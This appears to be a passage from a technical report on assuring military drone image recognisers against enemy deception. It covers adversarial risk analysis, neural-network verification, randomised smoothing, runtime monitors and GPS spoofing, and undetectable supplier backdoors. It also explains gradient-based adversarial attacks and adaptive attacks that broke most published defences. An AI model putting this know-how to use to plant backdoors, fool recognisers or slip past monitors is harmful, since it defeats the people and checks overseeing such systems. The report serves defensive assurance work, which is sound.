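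*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models an opponent who knows the classifier fully because the designer publishes it. The people being classified then change their features if the benefit exceeds the cost. In one example, a school uses the number of books in a home to predict a pupil's success, so parents can gain an advantage by buying an attic full of unread books. Rejection is worth −1 to an applicant and acceptance +1, so applicants will change their features from x to y to gain acceptance only if the cost c(x, y) is less than 2. The designer looks for the classifier that is most accurate after everyone has responded in the way that benefits them most.

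Whether the designer can find it depends on the costs. Hardt and colleagues call a cost separable if it has the form c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}. Books fit this form, since going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra 50. For separable costs, they proved that an efficient algorithm can get as close as the designer likes to the best possible accuracy. Roughly, it raises the threshold by the amount an applicant would spend to reach it. For general costs, they proved that even closely approximating the best accuracy is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that, under a similar assumption, no efficient method can always find even a local optimum.

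A truck detector should rely on features that are hard to change, such as wheelbase or engine heat, and not on colour. The designer doesn't need to know exactly how hard each feature is to change. Hardt and colleagues tried their method on 7,076 messages from Apontador, a Brazilian review site, half of them spam. They deliberately gave it the wrong cost function (its measure of that difficulty), and it still beat a standard classifier once spammers gamed the system even slightly.

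The model fits war less well for two reasons. First, the enemy's costs are hard to learn and can fall quickly, for instance when crews start to use stencils. Second, every applicant in the model wants to be accepted, whereas the crews want the drone to overlook their trucks and mark their dummies. Making the drone harder to fool with one trick may make it easier to fool with the other.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, do without the opponent's costs. As the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains, they assume instead that the data respond smoothly to changes in the model. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once a model with parameters θ is in use. Retraining fits each new model to the data that the last one provoked:

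θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss ℓ(Z; θ) over data Z drawn from D(θₜ).

A model is "performatively stable" if retraining it on the data that result from its use produces the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with one lowest point) and the data respond only mildly to changes in the model, with ε < γ/β. Here ε limits how far the data can move per unit of change in the parameters, γ measures how sharply the bowl curves, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold.

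They also showed that if any one condition fails, retraining may never converge. In one example, the model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. With each retraining, the prediction then alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

Crews choosing between nets and paint behave rather like this. Paint works best for them when the force uses A on less than a quarter of flights, and nets work best when it uses A on more. A tiny change in the mix can therefore switch every truck from one to the other, and no finite ε bounds that response. (A large army with many workshops might respond more gradually.) The losses of modern neural networks aren't strongly convex in their parameters either. Perdomo and colleagues also require that the same model always draw the same response, but crews who met a detector last year have learned from it.

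A stable detector can still perform badly. It might find only half the trucks and still be stable, if retraining on the trucks it meets can't improve it. There may also be no single stable model. For such cases, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) defines stability for a mixture of models, much as the force mixes A and B.

### Planning for the worst or forecasting the opponent

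The 67.5% mix is an example of minimax planning, which means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. Before soldiers had the mathematics, US doctrine had a similar rule that a commander should choose the course with the greatest promise of success in view of the enemy's capabilities. *Military Decision and Game Theory* (Haywood, 1954) compares this doctrine with game theory and calls the doctrine conservative.

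Adversarial risk analysis, as described by Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, instead forecasts what the opponent will do. The analyst assigns probabilities to what the opponent wants, believes and can do, draws many simulated opponents from those probabilities, and works out the action that would best serve each one. The share of simulated opponents who choose an action becomes its forecast probability. The analyst uses this forecast to pick the option with the best expected result.

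Suppose 200 of 1,000 simulated crews choose nets and 800 choose paint. Detector A should then find 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 90% = 78% of the trucks, and B should find 64%. The analyst fields A, expecting a result well above the minimax figure. If the forecast is wrong and every crew uses nets, A finds 30%.

The choice between A and B depends largely on how deeply a force expects its opponent to reason. A naive force fields B because it has the best average. Crews who expect B use paint. A force that expects paint fields A and finds 90%, but crews who expect A use nets, and the rate drops to 30%. Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely go beyond the second level of such reasoning, except in highly structured games such as chess. This is somewhat reassuring, but a military staff with months to plan may reason further than a volunteer in an experiment.

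The main objection to minimax is that preparing for the worst case can reduce performance when the enemy does something else. Banks and colleagues point out that opponents are often less ruthless or less calculating than game theory assumes. If the enemy has no nets, a force that uses the mix finds 67.5% of the trucks when it could have found 90% with A. Banks and colleagues also object that game theory usually requires each side to know the other's beliefs, and that it can give several solutions with no way to choose among them. These last two objections matter less here because the 67.5% follows from the table alone, whatever the crews believe.

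The objection to adversarial risk analysis is that someone has to supply the probabilities, and Banks and colleagues themselves call the probability of the opponent's action the most difficult quantity to obtain. The dispute is old. Kadane and Larkey, in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, held that players should maximise their expected gain given their own probabilities for the other side's moves. But according to *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, they also observed that no standard of rationality tells players how to form those probabilities. Harsanyi (1982), in a comment on their paper, objected that this approach ignores the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be.

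A forecast can also become wrong because the attacker learns of it. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two because the defenders will be ready for them, and the bottom two because those attacks will probably fail. The attacker therefore carries out the third.

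Keeping the forecast secret doesn't fully solve the problem, because the attacker may know more than the analyst. In another of their examples, one plan has a 60% chance of success and another has 30%, and defenders who expect the attacker to choose the better plan spend everything on stopping it. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether the better plan will work, and switches if it won't, concentrating on that plan saves an expected 540,000 lives, compared with 576,000 for splitting the defences. Like this attacker, truck crews who have tried their paint on a captured drone know in advance whether it will work.

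Brown and Cox were criticising conventional risk assessment, but they accept that analysts can and should model what an attacker might learn. Adversarial risk analysis can include this. In their reply to a critic, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), however, they insist that analysts can't base probabilities on knowledge they don't have. They recommend choosing the option with the best worst case across a set of plausible probabilities.

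If intelligence officers are confident that between 10% and 30% of trucks will have nets, A will find at least 72% of the trucks, and the force should field A. If they can only say between 20% and 50%, the best guarantee is again 67.5%, from the same mix as before. This wider forecast doesn't improve the guarantee because it includes 37.5%, the share at which both detectors do equally well. The calculation therefore shows whether a forecast justifies leaving the minimax mix.

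Engineers face the same choice when they train a detector. They can use the worst attack they can find or a probability distribution over attacks. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) shows that standard worst-case training is a limiting case of its probabilistic method, with all the probability on one attack. The paper also reports that training against a distribution can protect a model against kinds of attack absent from its training, but this doesn't give the probability that an enemy will use any of them.

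### What secrecy protects and what it costs

The two-detector game shows how much the enemy gains from seeing test results. If the force uses detector B and the crews have to guess between nets and paint, B finds 70% on average. If the crews have read the report, they choose paint and B finds 60%, so the leak lowers detection by 10 points. If the force uses detector A, the leak lowers it by 30 points. If the force uses the mix, the leak has no effect as long as the draw for each flight stays secret, and that is a much smaller secret to keep than a whole test programme.

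The test pictures are useful to an enemy even without the scores, because they show which nets, paints and camera angles the testers included and which they left out. If the enemy finds no striped trucks among 10,000 pictures, it has good reason to try painting stripes on its trucks first.

Secrecy tends to erode once a system is in use. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because information can get out and outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, thought it unrealistic to assume that attackers know a classifier perfectly, but they found efficient ways to learn enough about linear classifiers to attack them. A modern image recogniser is far more complicated, and crews on a road can't send it thousands of queries. But they learn something from every strike and every truck that drives past a drone unharmed.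 Anderson and Needham warn designers of security systems not to become an "oracle" that answers an opponent's questions by reacting to them.

Secrecy also keeps out people who might find mistakes. Anderson and Needham report that errors in two published security protocols went unnoticed for twelve and seventeen years. Needham had helped design the second protocol, and another researcher found its flaw. Each protocol was only a few lines long and open to any specialist. A secret test with thousands of pictures and a handful of cleared reviewers could easily contain mistakes that last as long. Publishing the test method but withholding the pictures and detailed scores would keep some outside scrutiny, and cleared reviewers from outside the programme could check the rest.

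A force may sometimes gain by disclosure. Brown and Cox suggest that revealing credible information about countermeasures can make an attack look less attractive. If a detector really finds 90% of trucks under every available net, the enemy may give up on nets when it hears this. The argument doesn't work for a detector with a known weakness.

A hidden test set also becomes less reliable as one's own developers reuse it. Suppose they submit 20 versions of a detector, each with a true detection rate of 40% on repainted trucks, and the testers score them all on the same 50 repainted trucks. If the versions' errors are independent, the best score will be about 53% by luck alone. Developers who keep that version and report its score will overstate its detection rate by about 13 points, even though nobody has seen the test pictures. The effect is smaller if the versions miss the same trucks, as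 versions of one program tend to do. Further rounds of testing make it worse, because the developers keep whichever changes happen to suit those 50 trucks.

Testers can keep a test useful for longer by limiting the number of submissions, reporting only a pass or a fail, and regularly replacing some of the pictures. They should also reserve one set for a single final test. Reserving a set is hardest for rare countermeasures, because a range with only 50 repainted trucks can't easily set half of them aside.

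### How long a test result lasts

A test result goes out of date even if it is kept perfectly secret, and a simple model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The original truck detector finds 95% of trucks in their current paint and 40% after the crews repaint. Suppose the crews need two weeks to respond to each new version of the detector, and the force then needs six weeks to collect pictures, retrain, test and install an update that restores the 95%. The crews then respond to the update, so the cycle repeats every eight weeks.

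The test score is right for two weeks in eight, a quarter of the time. Average detection over the cycle is

(2 × 95% + 6 × 40%) / 8 = 53.75%,

or about 54%. More generally, if the crews need a weeks to respond and the force needs u weeks to update, the score holds for a share a/(a + u) of the time. Only the ratio of the two matters. Cutting the update time from six weeks to three raises average detection to 62%, and so does anything that makes the crews take four weeks instead of two.

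Testing takes up part of the update time. If tests take two of the six weeks, skipping them would raise the average from 54% to about 58%, as long as untested updates work as well as tested ones. If untested updates find only 80% of the trucks in the new paint, the average is about 53%, no better than with testing. A short test for the most likely failures may therefore be worth more than a thorough one that finishes after the crews have repainted.

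The model leaves out that crews don't all repaint on the same day, that the force may take weeks to notice, and that some updates fail. A force that notices two weeks late effectively takes eight weeks to update, and its average falls to 51%. The model also assumes that crews can always find another paint scheme that works as well as the last, which gets harder as they run out of ideas.

It still shows why a buyer should consider more than a detector's highest score. A detector that found 60% of trucks whatever their paint would fail a contract that required 95%, but it would find more trucks over each eight-week cycle than the detector that passed.

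## Mathematical proof: what can be guaranteed and under which assumptions

Tests cover only the nets and paints that the testers tried, but a mathematical proof can cover every input in a defined set, including inputs that nobody has tried. Engineers call this a worst-case guarantee. Suppose they prove that no change below a certain size to a certain picture makes the truck detector miss the truck. Crews won't find such a change even if they read the proof, capture a drone and experiment for a year, so to fool the detector they will have to do something outside the set. How useful a guarantee is in war therefore depends on how much of what the crews can do falls inside the set, and on whether the proof's other assumptions hold.

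### How a verifier proves something about a network

A neural network passes numbers through layers of nodes. Each node multiplies numbers from the previous layer by weights and adds the results. Many networks then apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of permitted inputs and a condition on the output, and tries either to prove that the condition holds for every input in the set or to find a counterexample.

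Suppose one small part of the truck detector reacts to a change in brightness, x, which can be anything from −1 to 1. One node computes ReLU(x), another computes ReLU(−x), and the detector subtracts their sum from the truck's score. It will still mark the truck if the sum stays below 1.5. The verifier first computes bounds layer by layer, finding that each node's value lies between 0 and 1 and so the sum lies between 0 and 2. These bounds are too loose to prove that the sum stays below 1.5, because they allow both nodes to reach 1 together, which can't happen. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. When x is at least 0, ReLU(−x) is 0 and the sum is at most 1. When x is at most 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and the sum is again at most 1. These cases cover every permitted x, so no permitted change in brightness can make the detector miss the truck.

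With n such nodes there can be 2ⁿ cases, which for 300 nodes is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete, so verifiers will probably always be slow on some networks. In practice, the bounds often show that a node's sum is always positive or always negative over the permitted inputs, so the verifier doesn't have to split on that node. The best current tools use bounds that are linear functions of the input, which are tighter than fixed ranges because they keep track of nodes that rise and fall together.

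### From collision avoidance to pictures

Katz and colleagues tried their method on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The prototype consisted of 45 networks with 300 ReLU nodes each. Each network takes in five numbers describing the aircraft and a nearby intruder, such as their speeds and courses, and advises either a turn or "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and a turn if it is close and on a collision course.

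Some of the early proofs about these networks took days, and some never finished. Verifiers have become much faster since. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools answered all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of about two minutes for each. They proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. Across the competition's main track, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%. Its results varied a lot between types of network:

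| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| A smaller image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

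The results depend on more than network size. VGG-16 is by far the largest network here, but the competition included only 18 questions about it, some of which allowed just one pixel to change. The transformers are tiny, but their arithmetic is harder to bound, and the benchmark's designers had removed the easy questions. Another tool reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but the designers had also removed most cases with counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly reported a proof every time would have lost few points. The benchmark closest to the truck detector used a simplified object detector on pictures of 52 by 52 pixels. For 66 of 72 pictures, α,β-CROWN proved that at least one box would still find the object.

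Writing down what the verifier should prove is harder. For ACAS Xu, "far away" is an inequality between numbers, but nobody can write one for "a truck under a net". Engineers usually take a test picture instead and allow every pixel value to change by a small amount. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier gets right and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the answer.

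One benchmark in the competition used small photographs of ten kinds of object and classifiers trained to be easy to certify. One classifier had an ordinary accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0% against changes of up to 2 levels out of 255 in each pixel value. Another of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8 levels, had an ordinary accuracy of 57.2% and a certified accuracy of 35.5%. Eight levels is about 3% of the range from black to white, and white stripes on a green truck change the picture far more.

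Certified accuracy is still a test score. Each proof holds for one picture in the test set, so a tester who wants to predict the score on next month's pictures must again assume a random draw. The drone could run the verifier on each new picture in flight, but the enemy may already have altered that picture. *MRCert* (2026) therefore uses a stricter score, "round-trip" certified accuracy, which counts only pictures whose altered versions would also get both the right label and a proof.

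Verifiers have bugs like any other program. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer. The winner gave one such answer, and another tool gave 94. The second-place tool, which its makers wrote in two months with the AI system Claude Code, gave none. Rounding also causes problems, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules on rounding after finding that, in principle, two contradictory answers could both have counted as correct in earlier years. In the long run, they want each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, so that buyers don't have to trust the tool.

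### Randomised smoothing and its radius

A verifier has to follow the arithmetic of every layer, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee that holds for any classifier. They wanted a proof because stronger attacks had broken many defences that had seemed to work in tests. Their program adds random noise to every value in a picture, records the classifier's answer, repeats this many times and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

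Let pA be the probability that the classifier labels a noisy copy of the picture "truck", and pB the probability of the next most likely label. An opponent then changes the picture by an amount d, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the pixel values. If d is small compared with σ, noisy copies of the changed picture look much like noisy copies of the original, so the two probabilities can't change much.

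To find out how far, Cohen and colleagues considered every possible classifier with the same pA and looked for the one that the change hurts most. It turns out to be a classifier that divides the space of pictures with a flat boundary at right angles to the change. Its probability of answering "truck" falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. By the same argument, the rival answer's probability rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). "Truck" stays ahead as long as

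Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ > Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ,

and therefore as long as d is smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

R is the certified radius. No change smaller than R can alter the smoothed answer.

The program can't compute pA exactly, so it estimates pA from a sample. If all 300 noisy copies give "truck", then by the 3/n rule, pA is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence, and pB is at most 0.01. The rule's assumptions hold here because the program draws the noise itself and the enemy can't influence it. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.5, R = 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

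Suppose the truck takes up 5,000 pixel values (about 40 by 40 pixels, in three colours) and repainting shifts each of them by 0.5. Then d = 0.5 × √5,000, or about 35, which is thirty times the certified radius. To stay within the radius, the crew could shift only five values by 0.5, or all 5,000 by about 4 levels out of 255. With the same pA and pB, certifying a radius of 35 would require noise with a σ of about 15, which is 15 times the whole range from black to white, and no classifier could recognise a truck through that.

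A better proof can't extend the guarantee beyond R either, unless it uses more information than pA and pB. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any change larger than R, some classifier with the same pA and pB gives the wrong answer. The new paint may well not fool the truck detector, but only trials with painted trucks can show that.

On ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand kinds of object, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. Results have improved since, largely because newer versions clean up the noisy picture with a diffusion model before classifying it (*Dual Randomized Smoothing*, 2025). *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports a certified accuracy of 92.0% at a radius of 1.25, but this is for handwritten digits, which are much easier to recognise than trucks.

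### Certificates against patches

A crew might completely change just one part of the picture, for instance with a printed panel on the truck's roof. Such a change can be far larger than any certified radius, but other proofs use the fact that it is confined to a small area. *CertMask* (2025) states a typical threat model for ImageNet pictures, in which a square patch with any content can appear anywhere in the picture and cover 1%, 2% or 3% of the pixels.

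A defence called PatchCleanser covers part of the picture with a blank mask, runs the classifier, and repeats this with the mask in other positions. The masks are large enough, and their positions close enough together, that at least one hides the whole patch wherever it is. If the answers disagree, the program adds a second mask to decide which answer to use. To certify a clean test picture, it tries every pair of masks. If the classifier gives the right answer under all of them, no patch of the permitted size can change the result. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly and certified 62.1% against a patch covering 2% of the pixels.

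These figures depend heavily on how designers train the classifier. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tested PatchCleanser on two traffic-sign classifiers, against a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of the test pictures. Training the classifiers on masked pictures raised these shares to 53.5% and 60.0%, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 points.

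The researchers also attacked the defended classifiers with adversarial patches, and the classifiers got 80.9% and 85.7% of the pictures right. Under the worst possible patch, the first classifier's accuracy would be between the proven 53.5% and the measured 80.9%. It may be well below 80.9%, because the researchers designed their patches against the undefended classifier. They used 2,000 test pictures and inserted every patch digitally instead of photographing printed patches.

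Some defences guarantee only that a patch will either fail to change the answer or trigger a warning. This weaker guarantee is easier to certify. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports certified accuracy 0.5 to 5.8 percentage points below ordinary accuracy on three image datasets, at one setting of its method.

Patch certificates would help the truck detector less than they help a traffic-sign reader. A sign fills most of its picture, but a truck seen from a drone may take up only 2% of the pixels. A mask large enough to hide a 2% patch can then hide the whole truck, so the classifier can't recognise it. The program would therefore certify almost none of these pictures, whether the attack is a patch or a net over the whole truck.

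### Limiting what the drone may do

No proof about the recogniser covers a full repaint, so engineers can try to limit the harm a wrong answer does. One way is to add a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks a system while it is in use and restricts or stops it when a condition fails.

Suppose commanders allow a drone to release its weapon only inside a square 20 kilometres on a side. The monitor sits between the recogniser and the release mechanism and lets a release command through only if the drone's estimated position is inside the square. This takes a few lines of ordinary code, and engineers can prove that the monitor blocks every command when the estimated position is outside the square, whatever the recogniser's output. The proof does not depend on what trucks look like, so paint, nets and dummies cannot affect it.

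The guarantee is also narrow. A drone that attacks a farmer's tractor inside the square still satisfies it. The weapon may travel some distance after release, so the square has to be smaller than the area where the weapon is allowed to land. The release command must also have no other route to the weapon. The largest gap is that the drone's estimated position may differ from its true one.

If engineers know that the estimate is never wrong by more than e, they can close this gap with a margin. The monitor permits release only when the estimated position is at least e inside the boundary, so the true position must be inside the square. With an e of 50 metres, the drone can still use 99% of the square. With an e of 2 kilometres it can use 16 × 16 = 256 of the 400 square kilometres, or 64%, and with an e of 10 kilometres it can use nothing. One false position in the Flamborough Head trial was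 off by 22 kilometres, and a spoofer can choose the size of the error. Engineers relying on satellite navigation alone therefore have no safe value for e. The proof about the code still holds when the signals are false, but the drone may release its weapon outside the square.

### Independent sensors

One response is to give the monitor a position estimate from another source, such as an inertial navigation system, which tracks position by adding up the drone's own accelerations from a known starting point. It needs no outside signal that an enemy could jam or fake, but its error grows during the flight.

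Suppose the monitor permits release only if the satellite and inertial estimates are within a distance t of each other. If either estimate is within e of the truth, both are within e + t, and the monitor doesn't have to identify which one was right. If e is 1 kilometre and t is half a kilometre, a margin of 1.5 kilometres leaves 17 × 17 = 289 square kilometres, or 72% of the square. A spoofer can pull the satellite estimate away slowly enough to avoid a disagreement. But as long as the inertial error stays below 1 kilometre, the spoofer can't pull the satellite estimate more than 1.5 kilometres from the truth without causing the monitor to block the release.

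Using an inertial estimate alongside the satellite position replaces the assumption that the satellite position is right with the weaker one that at least one of the two estimates is. Engineers still have to check that the estimates are independent, because many navigation systems use satellite fixes to correct inertial drift, and false fixes can then pull both estimates the same way. Testers also cannot simply multiply failure rates. If each sensor fails on 1% of ordinary flights, random faults might affect both on one flight in 10,000, but an enemy who wants both to fail will attack both on the same flight.

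With three independent estimates, the monitor could take the middle north–south value and the middle east–west value. If any two of the three estimates are within e of the truth, both middle values are too, so the drone can continue with one false sensor. A camera that matches the ground below to a map could supply the third estimate, although smoke or fresh snow may hide the ground.

### What it costs to abstain

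When two estimates disagree, the monitor blocks the release. This abstention protects people outside the square, but it also helps the enemy. Enemy crews who can make the estimates disagree can use deception to stop every drone from releasing its weapon. That may be an acceptable failure for an attack drone, but an air-defence system that does not fire lets the missile through.

A recogniser can abstain too, by giving no answer when a picture looks unfamiliar. Testers should then report how often it answers as well as how often its answers are right. Suppose the truck detector answers on 90% of pictures, and 98% of its answers are right. After the crews repaint, 98% of its answers are still right, but it answers on only 20% of pictures, which makes it nearly useless.

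This example assumes that the detector notices the new paint, and there are mathematical limits on that. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies programs that learn only from familiar examples and must then separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. It calls the task learnable if some program's error approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of examples grows, whatever the familiar and unfamiliar inputs are. The paper proves that no program can do this if those inputs can be anything at all.

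Overlap is one reason. If a dummy looks exactly like a truck, the same picture belongs to both groups. The best way to treat that picture depends on how common dummies are, which the training pictures don't show. But Fang and colleagues found that the task can be impossible even without overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extended this result to any kind of classifier and any finite number of examples. Any finite set of training pictures fits infinitely many definitions of what else counts as familiar. A faded green truck that appears in none of them might be an ordinary truck that nobody had photographed or a new kind of dummy.

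*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to programs that only rank pictures from familiar to unfamiliar, so abstaining on just the most suspicious pictures doesn't avoid the problem.

Garov and Chaudhuri proved that a system can learn to abstain on unfamiliar inputs if each is more than some fixed distance from every familiar one. Fang and colleagues found the same for images that clearly differ from familiar ones in both subject and style. A truck detector can therefore learn to abstain on pictures of fish. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods may do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data have similar convenient properties. Fang and colleagues concluded that "we should not expect a universally working algorithm". In war, enemy crews reduce the distance between unfamiliar and familiar inputs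 by building dummies that look as much like trucks as possible.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A dishonest supplier can do more than the outside opponents considered so far, because it can build a backdoor into the model itself. The National Academies committee considered it intractable to test for every possible backdoor trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) goes further, proving under standard cryptographic assumptions that a supplier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect.

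"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows how a supplier could add a backdoor to any classifier using a digital signature, the same kind of code that proves who sent a message. Roughly, the altered classifier checks whether tiny details of the input form a valid signature and, if so, gives whatever answer the supplier wants. Only someone with the secret key can produce such an input. A buyer who can run both the original and the altered classifier, but can't look inside them, has no feasible way to find even one input on which they differ, so the acceptance test would give both the same score.

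"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves, for two relatively simple kinds of model, that a supplier can plant a backdoor that a buyer can't efficiently detect, even with the full network and all the training data. The supplier runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that start it off. The paper does not prove this for the large networks in modern image recognisers, and it leaves open which other training methods allow it.

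An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong answer. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that if a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers and someone found an undetectable backdoor for it, a supplier could build a classifier with an adversarial example near every input, and no efficient program could tell it from a robust one. If a verifier proved that no change in a given set alters the answer for one picture, that proof would still rule out every backdoor trigger in the set for that picture, whoever trained the network. But no efficient verifier could reliably complete such proofs even for the robust classifiers, because it could then distinguish them from the backdoored ones.

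Goldwasser and colleagues considered several ways to disarm a backdoor without finding it. The buyer could supply the random numbers and require a proof that the supplier ran the agreed training. This requires a lot of extra computing from the supplier, and it doesn't help a buyer who also relies on the supplier to choose the method. The buyer could train the network a little further, but backdoors based on signatures can survive this. Adding noise to each input, as in randomised smoothing, works if the buyer knows how large a change the trigger makes, but a supplier who knows how much noise to expect can design a larger trigger.

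### Claims and their assumptions

An engineer who uses a proof in an assurance case (the written argument that a system is fit for use) needs separate evidence for each of the proof's assumptions. The table lists claims that engineers can prove, some only for certain networks or images.

| Claim | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| No permitted change to this picture alters the network's answer | Every pixel value stays within the stated range; the verifier has no relevant bug; the installed network and its rounding match what the verifier checked |
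| The collision-avoidance network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and on a collision course | The speeds, courses and other inputs are true; the verifier is correct |
| The smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for any change smaller than R | The bounds on pA and pB hold, which sampling supports only to a chosen level of confidence; the total change is smaller than R |
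| No patch changes the answer for this picture | There is one patch, no larger than the stated size; the classifier gives the right answer under every pair of masks |
| The drone never releases its weapon when its estimated position is outside the area | The monitor's code runs as written; the release command has no other route |
| The drone never releases its weapon when its true position is outside the area | As above, and the position error never exceeds the margin |
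| The same, with two sensors that must agree within t | As above, except that only one of the two estimates has to be within e of the truth, and the margin is e + t |
| With enough examples, a program can learn to flag unfamiliar inputs | Every unfamiliar input is more than a fixed distance from every familiar one |

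## Laboratory attacks on image recognition and on its defences

For most image recognisers, engineers have either no proof of robustness or one that covers only very small changes. They can still test a recogniser by searching for altered pictures that it gets wrong. Researchers call the share of test pictures that a model still gets right under attack its robust accuracy. As with the patch defences, a model's accuracy under the worst permitted changes lies between its certified accuracy and its robust accuracy.

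### How a program searches for a wrong answer

During training, a program works out whether slightly increasing each weight in the network would raise or lower the error, then adjusts the weight to lower it. An attack applies the same calculation to the pixels and leaves the weights unchanged. It slightly brightens or darkens each pixel value, whichever would raise the error, and repeats this many times. After each step, it pulls back any value that has moved further than the test allows.

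Changes chosen this way do far more harm than random changes of the same size. Suppose the truck's score were a weighted sum of 5,000 pixel values, with weights of equal size w, some positive and some negative. If an attacker shifts every value by a small amount e in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 5,000ew. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change the score by √5,000 × ew, or about 71ew, so the attack's effect is about 70 times as large. Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows why a detector can work with a noisy sensor and still fail under an attack that changes the pixels no more than the noise did.

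The calculation needs the network's weights. An attacker who has them and fully knows any defence has "white-box" access. An attacker who can only submit pictures and read the scores has to estimate the effect of each change by trying many of them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that even an attacker who sees only the final label can sometimes do as well as one with the weights, if the search runs long enough. One of their attacks, which did use the weights, averaged over 20,000 noisy copies of the picture at each of 100 steps. That took about two million runs of the model for a single picture, which is practical only for someone who holds a copy of the model.

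The result also depends on how much the test lets the attacker change the image. Many laboratory tests use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, showing ten kinds of object, including trucks and ships. The attacker may usually change each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255. With no limit, every classifier's accuracy should drop to 0%, since the attacker could replace a picture of a truck with one of a ship.

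A figure for accuracy under attack means little unless the tester also states how much access the attacker had to the model and how much the attacker could change the image. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) offers an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy against an attacker with full access to the model who can change each pixel value by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

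### Thirty-two defences and a second round of tests

Researchers have proposed many defences against such attacks, usually reporting good test results. Three papers, all co-written by Nicholas Carlini, retested 32 of these defences. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten methods for detecting altered pictures. Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from papers at a leading machine-learning conference of 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues tested thirteen from three such conferences, twelve for images and one for speech. In each case the researchers knew how the defence worked and designed their attack around it, a method known as an adaptive attack. Only two of the 32 defences did as well as their designers had reported.

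The table gives some of the results. The first row shows the share of altered pictures that the method detected, and the other rows show robust accuracy.

| Retested by | Defence | Earlier or weaker attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | Extra output class for altered pictures | 98.5% | 0% |
| Athalye and colleagues | Transforming the picture before classifying it | over 60% | 0% |
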